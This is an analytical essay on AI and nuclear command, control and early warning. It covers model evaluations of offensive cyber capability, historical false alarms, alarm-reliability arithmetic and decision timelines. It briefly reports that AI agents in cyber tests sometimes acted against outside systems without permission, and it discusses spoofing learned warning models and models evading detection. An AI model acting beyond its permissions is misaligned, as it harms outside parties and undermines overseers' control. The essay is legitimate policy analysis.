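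Other software looks for unusual behaviour that could indicate an intruder, such as a maintenance account copying files at night. It can then block the account or disconnect part of the network. Disconnecting a command centre stops an intruder from spreading, but it may also stop orders from leaving, which is what the attacker wants. An attacker who knows how the alarm works could set it off on purpose. A backup route for orders that doesn't depend on the disconnected part would limit the damage.

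Unlike these measures, which can stay inside the defender's own systems, counter-intrusion means breaking into the attacker's computers to watch its preparations, delete its tools or shut it down. Attackers often work through hijacked machines, so a counter-attack may hit a hospital or a university in a third country. Automating counter-intrusion adds another risk. AISI has reported that AI agents in cyber tests have sometimes acted against outside systems without permission. The agents could also be very capable. Sabin (2026), in Axios's *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter, reports that US Cyber Command intends to test and deploy the strongest available models, whatever country they come from. The command conducts attacks as well as defence, so a foreign government that learns of a new system there can't easily tell whether it is for attack or defence.

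### What tests measured in 2026

Models improved quickly at attacking computer networks in 2026. AISI measures this by the length of task a model can complete with an 80 percent chance of success, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had well exceeded the faster trend. The estimates are rough, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

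AISI also built simulated networks for models to attack. Taking over the company network in one of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April. A later version finished it in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. AISI designed Cooling Tower around industrial control equipment, which is somewhat closer to military hardware than an office network is.

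None of these results shows that anyone can break into NC3. The simulated networks were small, and the models had access from the start. Nobody was defending the networks, and the models weren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI says it can't tell whether the models would succeed against well-defended systems, and it is building tests with active defences to find out.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real, current software and hardware products with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system that let the model run commands on the server. It solved none of the challenges in the hardest category and did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

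OpenAI makes a stronger claim, that with the right tools and access Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. Both statements can be true, since "many" need not include the best-protected systems. An NC3 attacker would also have to get the tools and access first, which is most of the difficulty. Irregular's evasion tests give another reason for caution about nuclear uses, because an attacker planning a first strike might have to stay hidden for months. Astra succeeded in 52 percent of these tests and its predecessor in 51 percent, so it was much better at finding flaws but hardly any better at avoiding detection.

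A large AI lead, which Pimpale (2026) warns about in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, may not last long in cyber skills. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the strongest models with two Chinese ones that anyone can download, and found the Chinese models four to seven months behind. AISI doesn't predict that this gap will last, and a government may have better models that nobody outside it has tested. But if the measured gap is a fair guide, a state that used its lead to find flaws in a rival's systems would have only a few months before the rival had similar tools to look for those flaws and repair them.

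Public tests measure attack much better than defence. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can usually find it for the system's owner too, and the owner has the source code and doesn't have to hide. But nobody has published a comparable measurement of how quickly a military can fix the flaws that models find, so the tests don't show whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

### Defence before launch

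Left-of-launch defence can use the same skills to disable an opponent's missiles on the ground. The New Republic credits such operations with setting back North Korea's missile tests during Barack Obama's presidency. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, because new missiles often fail without sabotage.

A government that expects a launch within minutes has good reasons to want the option of stopping the missile on the ground with a cyber attack. This avoids the problem of decoys and may kill nobody. If a small nuclear state has already started a war and is preparing to fire, few people would object to disabling the missile first.

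Software that stops one missile from launching without authorisation could also stop a whole force from retaliating. The attacker would have to plant it in peacetime, because getting into a missile system takes so long. If Chinese engineers found such software in their launchers, an American assurance that it was only for emergencies would not mean much to them, because they would expect to find the same software before a first strike.

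American policy makes the distinction harder to believe. A 2019 US missile defence review treated attacks on missiles before launch, interceptors, and passive protection such as hardening as parts of one defensive effort. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued at the time that this amounted to a first-strike capability. The New Republic reports that General Guetlein has since told the Washington Examiner that left-of-launch (pre-launch) counterattacks will be a core part of Golden Dome. Russia and China objected in a joint statement that the programme encouraged new ways of destroying missiles and their supporting infrastructure before launch.

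Acting before launch also depends on predicting the launch correctly. Rhombus Power, an AI company, reportedly tracks North Korean launches for an unnamed government. According to The New Republic, it made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which about 25,000 were accurate. These figures don't measure how well the software predicts launches, but an error rate above one in five would be alarming in a system that decides when to attack nuclear missiles.

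The danger is probably greatest when a state has a small arsenal. In its 2022 nuclear law, which Schneider quotes, North Korea threatens to use nuclear weapons if its leaders judge that a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" is coming. If they believed that hackers were about to disable their few missiles, they might fire while they still could. Russia has many more missiles, of several kinds, and could lose some without losing its ability to retaliate.

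### When better defence raises the alarm

Cyber defence can make a crisis more stable by protecting the means of retaliation, as Schelling's hardened shelters do. This works best when the rival knows that the defender repairs its systems quickly, even if it knows nothing else about the repairs.

But a defender who searches more thoroughly will also find more intrusions. States constantly spy on each other's nuclear forces, partly to reassure themselves that no attack is coming. An intruder who can read messages may be able to alter or block them later, so code planted for spying can look like code planted for sabotage. Suppose a government installs a better scanner during a crisis and finds five intrusions in a week. The intrusions may be several years old, but they could look to its leaders like a sudden campaign against NC3.

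An automatic response can alarm the other side. If a defender disconnects its nuclear networks and switches to backup radios, foreign intelligence services lose signals they usually monitor. A state preparing to launch might do the same. The rival may assume that a leader ordered the change, when software made it in seconds because of a suspicious login. Doing as much of the searching and repair as possible in peacetime would reduce this danger, as would telling the other side in advance what a routine disconnection looks like.

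A discovered intrusion also leaves both sides uncertain, because the defender can't know whether it has found everything and the attacker can't know whether what remains will still work. Schneider's review of the evidence suggests that this uncertainty is less likely to cause escalation than many strategists fear. In studies of real cyber operations, war games and survey experiments, researchers have found little sign that cyber attacks make crises more violent, and people tend to be very cautious about nuclear alarms that might have a cyber cause. This evidence is limited, because none of the real cases was a known attack on a nuclear-armed state's command system during a nuclear crisis. In the 2023 war game, uncertainty restrained the vulnerable teams, while the teams that used nuclear weapons all had a cyber weapon they expected to work. Automated repair could therefore help most by making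 such cyber weapons unreliable well before a crisis begins.

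## Does AI make nuclear early warning more reliable?

Secure command links don't prevent false warnings. AI could probably prevent some kinds of false alarm, and the American warning system already uses some machine learning. It is much harder to show that a learned model would correctly handle the kind of rare, strange events that caused the worst past false alarms. In a crisis, leaders have reason to believe an alarm even from a mediocre system.

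### How a warning reaches leaders

As in missile defence, the earliest signal comes from infrared satellites. The United States launched its first Defense Support Program satellite in 1970. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force has now retired the last two.

Ground radars detect the missiles later, once they have climbed above the horizon. A timeline by Global Zero (2020), which campaigns against nuclear weapons, puts radar confirmation of a long-range attack at 10 to 15 minutes after launch. That leaves 15 to 20 minutes before impact. A missile from a nearby submarine may allow much less time.

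The two kinds of sensor respond to different physical events, an arrangement known as dual phenomenology. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), US senators Hart and Goldwater call it a fundamental feature of the system. The old satellites could detect forest fires and volcanoes, but radar would not find a missile rising from them. A dead rocket falling back to Earth reflects radar but has no burning engine for a satellite to detect. Something that causes a false alarm in one kind of sensor therefore seldom causes one in the other. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* mentions a third kind of sensor, which detects nuclear explosions, but it can confirm an attack only after the first weapon has gone off.

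People then judge what the data mean. In 1980, duty officers at four command posts began by discussing a detection in a "missile display conference". If the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, thought the threat might be real, higher-ranking officers joined a "threat assessment conference". The last step was a "missile attack conference" with the president. In 1979 officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and 78 more about possible threats to North America. Hart and Goldwater count four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

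AI could help before the officers start talking. Agahi suggests that it could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, and detect faulty sensors. Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge* gives the example of software that immediately identifies the type of missile a warning crew is tracking. Some machine learning is already in use. In September 2025 the Space Force accepted new ground software, called FORGE, for processing data from warning satellites. *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system* (Oxford, 2025) quotes an executive of the contractor, SciTec, who said that AI and machine learning "throughout the stack" were making the system dramatically more sensitive, but gave no figure for false alarms.

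A more sensitive early-warning system detects fainter missiles, but it also picks up more fires, reflections and noise. Hart and Goldwater called the balance between detecting missiles and avoiding false alarms "a continuing problem", and AI does not remove it. A better model lets a military reduce false alarms, detect fainter missiles, or do some of each. Since rivals are building missiles that are harder to track, the military has good reason to use much of the improvement to increase sensitivity.

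### What went wrong in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's computers showed a large Soviet attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had mistakenly put a training tape into a live computer. The president's emergency aircraft took off without him. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that within minutes officers had checked the raw satellite data and the radars, and neither showed an attack. Some officers had doubted the warning from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

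On 3 June 1980 a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. A faulty chip was changing zeros to twos at random in the messages NORAD sent to other command posts. The officers soon realised something was wrong, because the numbers followed no logical pattern and differed from one command post to another. Their direct feed from the satellites and some of the radars also showed no missiles. Three days later, engineers reproduced the fault, and the crews started their engines again. A memo published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, records that the second alert lasted 17 minutes.

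The Soviet alarm of September 1983 came at a worse time. *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (The World, 2015) reports that a secret American review, completed in 1990, concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger" by the time of the alarm. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) describes how Stanislav Petrov's console reported five American missiles at its highest level of confidence. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missiles. Petrov, who knew that the system could fail, reported a malfunction. He later said that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles.

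If Petrov had reported an attack, more senior officers and political leaders would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, and Soviet radars would have found no missiles. Nazir and Imtiaz's claim that retaliation would have been almost certain is therefore too strong. But nobody knows what those leaders would have decided with only a few minutes.

In January 1995 a Russian radar correctly detected a rocket rising from Norway. The rocket was carrying scientific instruments, and Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. By most accounts, the alert went up to President Boris Yeltsin. In a set of slides, the physicist Theodore Postol (2022) compares the rocket's path with an attack that Russian planners had reason to fear, in which a single nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere blinds the radars before the main attack arrives. No missiles followed,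 and the rocket flew away from Russia.

### What an alarm is worth

How much an officer should trust an alarm depends partly on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and a sensor detects 99.9 percent of attacks but raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about once in 27 years. In a million days there would be about one attack and 100 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of alarms would be real.

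In general, if p is the chance of an attack that day, d the share of attacks that the sensor detects and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack, then

Chance that an alarm is real = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

Now suppose better software cuts false alarms to one in a million days. An alarm on an ordinary day is then right about half the time. In a crisis where leaders put the chance of an attack that day at 1 percent, even the first sensor's alarm is right about 99 percent of the time.

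| Illustrative chance that an alarm is real | One false alarm in 10,000 days | One false alarm in a million days |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, attack chance one in a million | 1% | 50% |
| Crisis, attack chance 1% | 99% | 99.99% |

The crisis changes the likelihood that an alarm is true more than a better sensor does. Making the sensor a hundred times better takes an alarm on an ordinary day from almost certainly false to as likely true as false. During the crisis, an alarm from the old sensor is almost certainly true, even though the sensor has not improved. This may be part of why officers in 1979 found their alarm easy to doubt.

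The 1 percent figure is a guess, however, and frightened leaders may guess too high. If the true chance of an attack that day is one in 10,000, the first sensor's alarm is right only about half the time, while leaders would think it 99 percent certain to be right. The better sensor's alarm would still be right about 99 percent of the time, so overestimating the danger would mislead them much less. The best reason to want better software is probably that it makes false alarms rarer. In a 30-day crisis, the chance of at least one falls from 0.3 percent to 0.003 percent.

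In a tender, the Pentagon asked for threat software that gives "confidence-scored alerts", Military Times reports, and such a score hides the same problem. Suppose engineers train a model on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and it gives an alert a score of 99 percent. The score is right if half of all events are attacks. If only one event in a million is an attack, about one in 10,000 alerts with that score is for a real attack. Engineers can correct the score, but to do so they have to choose a figure for the chance of an attack, which satellites don't measure.

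### Learning from attacks that never happened

Horowitz's concern about simulated training data applies more to recognising an attack than to detecting a launch. Militaries have recorded decades of missile tests, space launches and conventional wars, including the Iraqi missiles that American satellites detected in 1991. A model can therefore learn from real cases what a rocket engine looks like from orbit. But no one has data on hundreds of nuclear missiles arriving while the enemy jams the radars and attacks the satellites.

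Engineers have to simulate the attacks used to train a warning model, and the simulations reflect what they expect an attack to look like. The false data in 1979 came from a simulated attack, so a model trained on similar simulations might well have classified it as real. Petrov's reasoning shows the opposite risk, that a model could dismiss a real attack. He expected a massive attack, so a warning of five missiles made him suspicious, and he was right. A model trained only on simulations of massive attacks might also dismiss five missiles, even if an enemy really had begun with a few missiles aimed at the capital.

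In 1960, a new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a false warning, according to a history published by the National Security Archive. Any engineer could have added the moon to the list of harmless objects afterwards, but nobody had done so before the false warning. A learned model can also fail on objects its developers did not anticipate, and it may place an unfamiliar object in a familiar category with high confidence.

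New missile types cause this problem regularly. Even in 1980, the warning system compared each heat source with those of Soviet missiles it had recorded earlier, and it could have no record of a missile that had never flown. In AFA's recorded panel *Missile Warning and Tracking for Next-Gen Threats* (2025), Colonel Ernest Schmitt, who commanded the Space Force's missile-warning unit, said his crews had changed their procedures and adjusted software to adapt systems designed for ballistic missiles to newer threats, such as hypersonic weapons. Developers could also make a model report "unfamiliar" instead of guessing. This would show the model's uncertainty, but officers would still have the harder task of judging whether the signal was an attack.

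A warning system may identify a missile correctly without establishing whether it is part of an attack. In March 1980 Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands for training. Such launches were routine, but projections showed that one missile might land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to the White House memo *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). NORAD called a threat assessment conference. The missiles were real, and only the Soviet purpose was in doubt. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (RSIS, 2026), a commentary from a Singaporean research school, makes a similar point about current exercises around Taiwan, where the same movements could be a political signal or preparation for war. Software can find past cases that look similar, but it can't observe what the other side's leaders intend.

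### Deceiving the warning system

An enemy planning a first strike would want the warning software to misclassify its missiles as something harmless, such as a space launch. The enemy could vary the engine burn or flight path in its tests and watch how American forces react. This might reveal a little about what the software detects, but the enemy could never be sure that the trick would work on hundreds of missiles at once. Radars would probably detect most of the missiles later.

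Faking an attack seems less useful, since the victim might respond with real weapons. But Horowitz includes third parties among those who might spoof or hack a warning algorithm, and a group that wanted two nuclear powers to fight would not care which fired first. Such a group would struggle to produce enough heat to imitate hundreds of rocket engines, so it would more likely insert false data into a network. If the algorithm is a learned model, a small alteration might be enough, because tiny changes to an image can change such a model's answer while the image still looks normal to a person.

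An enemy could also use repeated false alarms to make the crew stop believing the system. If the enemy could cause a false alarm on half of all days in the crisis example, only about 2 percent of alarms would be real, and the crew could reasonably ignore them. Hart and Goldwater had a similar worry about June 1980. They thought the officers had handled the stray data well, but wondered whether they could have dealt with a real attack just afterwards.

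### When one model reads every sensor

Agreement between satellites and radars makes an alarm far more reliable than a modest improvement in either would. Suppose each raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, for unrelated reasons. Both would give false alarms on the same day only once in 100 million days. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, a joint alarm would be right about 99 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for either sensor alone. Requiring both slightly raises the chance of missing an attack, from 0.1 to 0.2 percent if each sensor misses attacks independently.

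That calculation is valid only if the satellite and radar errors are unrelated. If one in ten of the satellites' false alarms also appears in the radar data because the same faulty software processes both, a joint alarm is right only about 9 percent of the time. Even if the overlap is one in a hundred, a joint alarm is right only about half the time.

A model that combines all the data could create such an overlap even when it works as designed. When a satellite reports a launch, the model can predict where the missile should be ten minutes later and treat a faint radar echo there as a detection. This is a sensible way to find a missile that radar barely detects, but if the satellite was wrong, the model may count an echo from birds or debris as confirmation. The officer sees a satellite detection and a radar detection, and may not realise that the second depended on the first.

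Colonel Robert Davis, who bought warning satellites for the Space Force, said on the AFA panel that the new US networks in low and medium orbit were designed to be mostly independent of each other. A failure in one should therefore leave the other working. But three "fusion engines" on the ground, including FORGE, combine their data, and software there could still introduce the same error into both.

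Officers recognised the 1979 and 1980 alarms as false by comparing processed data with data straight from the sensors, which suggests a remedy that needs no AI. After 1980 the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had orders to make that comparison, under most conditions, before sending crews to their bombers. A modern centre could keep separate models for satellites and radars, train them on different data, and show officers each result before any program combines them. The centre would lose some ability to find faint missiles, but that seems acceptable for a warning that might lead to nuclear retaliation, since a large attack would not depend on one faint missile.

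### Could AI catch the next false alarm?

Supporters of AI can point out that people also make mistakes. Horowitz notes that tired or undertrained people make fatal errors, and that algorithms might perform better. He adds that militaries want their systems to work and test them strictly. Faster recognition might also give leaders more time to think. In this view, good software would consistently recognise false alarms, as Petrov did.

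The historical alarms give this argument mixed support. A model trained on enough images of sunlit clouds might have rejected the 1983 signal, but once someone understood the cause, a Soviet engineer could also have written a rule to do so. Software that searched government notices might have connected the 1995 rocket with Norway's announcement. A program that compared radar tracks with a catalogue of objects in orbit might have prevented the alarm of 3 October 1979, when a radar mistook an old rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how William Odom, a White House military aide, wondered how to use the four or five minutes before the expected impact.

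The training tape and the faulty chip are poorer examples because NORAD dealt with them mainly through ordinary engineering. It added checks on outgoing messages and, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, built a separate site for testing software to keep test data out of the live system. An anomaly detector might have found the chip sooner, but a simple comparison of the messages going in and coming out was enough.

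If AI did reduce false alarms, both sides could benefit. In Schelling's account of imperfect warning, one state's fear of the other's false alarms gives it a reason to strike early. More reliable warning weakens that reason, especially when the warning system is new. China is developing the ability to launch on warning, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* warns that this gives false signals more chances to cause escalation. The United States would be safer if China's satellites and radars made fewer mistakes. The benefit would shrink if either government trusted its improved system enough to rely more on launch on warning.

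Waiting for false alarms is a slow way to test whether AI makes warning more reliable. As a rough statistical rule, if a system runs for N days without a false alarm, one can be 95 percent confident only that its false-alarm rate is below about 3 in N per day. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 days would therefore take 30,000 days without a false alarm, or about 82 years, and showing a rate below one in a million days would take more than 8,000 years. The Defense Support Program lasted about 56 years. Even if a new model processed data from every day of the program without a false alarm, that would show only that its rate is below about one in 7,000 days.

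Testers can learn faster by choosing difficult cases. They could run the software on recordings of past false alarms that the developers had never seen, and have a separate team invent faults, unfamiliar missiles and deceptive signals. To measure how much independence the sensors had lost, they would also need to feed errors into one sensor at a time and count how often the other sensor's result changed. After that, they could run the model alongside the existing system for several years without sending its alerts to commanders, while officers recorded every disagreement between the two. These tests could show whether the new system made fewer mistakes than the old one on the same difficult cases, but they would not establish the one-in-a-million figure, because testers can try only the situations they think of.

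Horowitz's confidence in military testing seems slightly too high given the Pentagon's recent record. An internal report of January 2026 on a new network of missile-warning satellites said that the programme had put delivery ahead of "assured performance", according to The Straits Times' *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects*. The report said there was a high probability that the Space Force would discover critical defects only once the satellites were in orbit, but that the contractors were making progress on the problems.

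Reassuring a rival would also require making some information public. Russia and China can't inspect American warning software, and the United States can't inspect theirs. But governments could publish how often their systems raise false alarms and how far each alarm gets before someone stops it. Hart and Goldwater published such figures in 1980, during the Cold War.

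## What happens to decision time when attacks come at machine speed?

AI could save a few minutes in a nuclear alert, mostly in the steps before the president starts to deliberate. Whether that gives leaders longer to think depends on how both militaries use the saved time and how much a country would lose by waiting. The tightest deadlines come from missiles, bombers and command posts that an attack could destroy before they were used, so a government whose forces can survive an attack doesn't have to meet those deadlines.

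### Half an hour, step by step

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) breaks down the American response to a Russian missile attack minute by minute. Satellites detect the launch in about a minute. By minute 4, warning crews must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles are heading for North America. If confidence is medium or high, officers call the president and try to bring in advisers by about minute 9. The head of Strategic Command then takes about a minute to explain the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, measured mainly in Russian civilian deaths. The president then has seven minutes to decide.

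The deadline falls at minute 17 because launching also takes time. The Pentagon's war room checks the president's identity against a code and sends an order half the length of a tweet. Crews authenticate it and unlock their missiles. The first missiles leave their silos at about minute 22 and the last at about minute 27, when the first Russian warheads may already be landing.

Other estimates differ partly because they time different things. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, allows two minutes to launch silo missiles and 12 to launch submarine missiles, which leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for everything else. War on the Rocks allows five minutes for the launch sequence, about the same as Blair's estimate of the time between the president's order and the first launch. A 1975 RAND report described by the National Security Archive (2019) estimated that missiles would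 reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

A submarine can fire from much closer. A missile launched on an ordinary arc from 2,000 kilometres away would take roughly 12 minutes to arrive. As an illustration, the table applies Blair's timings to such a flight.

| Step | Intercontinental missile (minutes after launch) | Nearby submarine (minutes after launch) | What AI could save |
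|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 0–1 | 0–1 | Seconds |
| Crews assess it | 1–4 | 1–4 | Perhaps a minute or two |
| Officers reach the president and advisers | 4–9 | 4–9 | Some time setting up the call |
| President hears the threat and options | 9–10 | 9–10 | Little, though displays could be clearer |
| President decides | 10–17 | No time left | Nothing directly |
| Officers send the order, crews unlock missiles | 17–22 | 10–15 | Perhaps a minute |
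| Missiles leave their silos | 22–27 | 15–20 | Nothing |
| First enemy warheads land | 27–30 | 12 | Nothing |

In the submarine case, even if the president decided instantly, the first silo missile could not launch until three minutes after the warheads landed. If AI halved the nine minutes between detection and the end of the briefing, the president could start deliberating at minute 5.5. The time to decide would then grow from 7 minutes to 11.5 in an intercontinental attack, and the president would have 1.5 minutes in a submarine attack.

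The extra time is less useful than it looks, because radar would still not confirm an intercontinental attack until 10 to 15 minutes after launch. A president who insisted on that confirmation would still have only two to seven minutes left. Sending the order faster would add a little time, but the checks at that stage help prevent mistakes. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

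The five minutes allotted for reaching the president may be the least certain part of the timeline. Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) recounts that after a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that held his code card, and the FBI later found the card in a hospital bin. Blair writes that advisers also sometimes fail to join the call in time, both in exercises and in real events. Regular rehearsal might therefore save as much time as new software.

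A missile on a flatter path, called a depressed trajectory, would arrive sooner still. The CIA (1982) judged that Soviet submarine missiles would need extensive modification or redesign to fly this way, and saw no evidence that Moscow was working on it. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that existing American and ex-Soviet missiles could use such paths to attack bomber bases from up to about 2,000 kilometres away. Hitting hardened targets such as silos would require a manoeuvrable warhead. The main danger would therefore be to bombers and leaders, and a president might worry most about being killed before giving an order.

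Stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast may give no warning. Blair thinks American sensors would probably miss them for their whole flight, in which case there would be no alert for AI to process faster.

### What "machine speed" means

"Machine speed" can describe weapons, computers or decisions, and one can get faster without the others doing so. An intercontinental missile takes about as long to arrive as it did in the 1960s, no matter how fast the computers tracking it are. Software may sort a thousand radar tracks in a second, but a leader has to respond that quickly only if the country would lose something by waiting.

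The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, carried out a study of the president's decision time that Congress had ordered in 2018. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) thought that the most likely reason for a prompt American nuclear decision would be an enemy's use of nuclear weapons in a regional war. The president would then have hours or a few days. The president might have minutes or hours to decide whether to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could fire them. The deadline would be tightest if an attack were about to destroy American missiles or cut the command links, but they considered this the least likely case.

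A faster computer helps most in the rarest situation, the one with a fixed deadline. In a regional war, the president would gain more from knowing what the enemy wanted, and a faster computer doesn't provide that knowledge.

### Who gets the extra minutes?

The hopeful argument is that a state which detects and understands an attack sooner has more time to think. Chambers and colleagues recommend better sensors, better displays for the president and, above all, earlier warning that an enemy is preparing to use nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, teams tracked the routine behaviour of Soviet nuclear forces every day, but the study found that this practice had declined. Software could do much of this monitoring. If it detected unusual activity at submarine bases a day before a launch, officials could prepare options and find the president in advance, which would help far more than saving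 two minutes during the alert.

The pessimistic argument is that militaries use the time to act sooner, and early warning of nuclear attack is a precedent. In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor and White House science adviser, noted that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch could give the United States time to fire its missiles before they were destroyed. The new early-warning radars then gave commanders 15 minutes' notice and, according to the National Security Archive, a rudimentary ability to launch on warning. To use it, they had to decide within those 15 minutes. By 1968 a Strategic Air Command history called "fire on warning" the best military answer to a possible submarine attack on the missile silos. The Carter and Reagan administrations wrote launch on warning into the war plans.

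Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, described the result as a system "designed for speed and decisiveness", in a remark quoted in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*

Faster computers can give a state's leaders more time to decide, and they keep that time even if a rival buys faster computers too. If Russia processes radar data twice as fast, missiles still take just as long to fly between Russia and the United States. The leaders lose the extra time if the rival also uses AI to attack faster. Suppose a country's mobile launchers can stay hidden for an hour after leaving base, and its leaders need 40 minutes to consult. They have 20 minutes to spare. If the rival's software cuts the time needed to find and hit a launcher to 15 minutes, they are 25 minutes short. Even if their own software halves the consultation, they are still 5 minutes short.

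This kind of race is more likely in a conventional war than during the flight of an intercontinental missile. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armaments, examine it in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). They look at AI outside nuclear command, especially software that helps officers decide by describing a situation, predicting what comes next or recommending an action. They think it could shorten the time that officers and leaders take over each decision, and so make misjudgement more likely. They are more confident in its predictions of where a missile will land than in its predictions of what an enemy intends. They also worry that officers may not have time to check its output, even if they understand how it works.

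The effect on nuclear weapons would come through entanglement. A commander using fast targeting software might hit a missile unit that the enemy uses for both conventional and nuclear warheads before anyone in the capital had considered how the enemy would interpret the strike. SIPRI's analysis draws on theory and past cases, and it doesn't measure how much decision time AI has removed in any war.

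A state that fears running out of time can adopt launch on warning, mainly to avoid losing its missiles, or pre-delegation, in case it loses its leader. Launch on warning keeps the decision with the leader but forces it into the incoming missiles' flight time, when a false alarm could be fatal. Dwight Eisenhower used pre-delegation in the late 1950s, when he authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack had begun and they couldn't reach him. Pre-delegation makes an attack on the capital less rewarding, but it lets more people start a nuclear war by mistake. A commander in the field may also know less than the president about what is happening elsewhere.

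The hopeful argument is therefore strongest when leaders keep the time saved, the opponent doesn't shorten its attack to match, and independent evidence arrives before the deadline. The pessimistic argument is strongest when both sides have weapons they could lose within minutes and each is trying to find the other's. Missile flight times affect the hopeful argument's conditions only if one side moves its launchers closer, which it can do without AI.

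### Forces that can wait

Schelling's rule about two possible mistakes also applies to a leader facing an alarm. Let M be the harm from launching on a false alarm, and L the extra harm from waiting when the attack is real. On those terms, launching makes sense only if the chance that the attack is real is greater than

M ÷ (M + L)

If a state would lose its entire deterrent by waiting, its leaders might rate L as high as M, and would launch once they thought the attack more than 50 percent likely. If submarines at sea could retaliate anyway, L might be only a hundredth of M, and the leaders should be more than 99 percent sure of the attack before launching. Even that threshold wouldn't always prevent a launch, since a crisis alarm in the earlier example was about 99 percent likely to be real. But the leaders would also have much less reason to decide before the warheads landed, when they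 would know whether the attack was real.

In Blair's timeline, American retaliation depends little on minute 17. The submarines start launching at 35 to 40 minutes, after the first Russian warheads have landed, and could still launch an hour later if they survived and could receive an order. Chambers and colleagues say that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning, and judge that the pressure to launch silo missiles would be high only during a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. They also recommend protecting command links, because a president who expected to lose contact with the forces might feel pressed to act even if the weapons were safe.

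They still wanted to keep the option of launching quickly. A Russian planner who can't be sure of catching American missiles in their silos has less reason to attempt a disarming strike. That benefit shrinks as American submarines become more secure, because they would survive the strike anyway, but the danger from a false alarm does not shrink in the same way.

According to a SIPRI paper, faster decisions would probably affect nuclear powers differently. Russia and the United States can launch within minutes, so faster decisions expose them more to error. France has no launch-on-warning policy or capability. China and India have promised not to use nuclear weapons first and usually store warheads apart from launchers, which would slow them in a crisis. China, however, is developing the ability to launch on warning. Smaller arsenals, such as North Korea's, India's and Pakistan's, may also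 become more vulnerable, according to the paper.

The war in Ukraine gives some reason to doubt that attacks on nuclear forces quickly lead to nuclear use. According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 mentions drones among the air attacks that could justify a nuclear response, but Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. Russia has a large arsenal, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons that could complete a first strike.

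### India and Pakistan in May 2025

Neighbours such as India and Pakistan have far less time to decide how to respond to a missile than the United States and Russia do. A missile flying at a kilometre a second covers 300 kilometres in five minutes. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. On 10 May India attacked several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, near the army's headquarters in Rawalpindi.

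Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said later that his government had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an Indian BrahMos cruise missile heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. Outsiders can't confirm this, and Pakistan had an interest in making the strike sound reckless. But the figure is physically plausible, because a BrahMos flies at nearly a kilometre a second. It would cover about 30 to 45 kilometres in that time, which is roughly the distance at which a ground radar can first detect something flying just above the surface.

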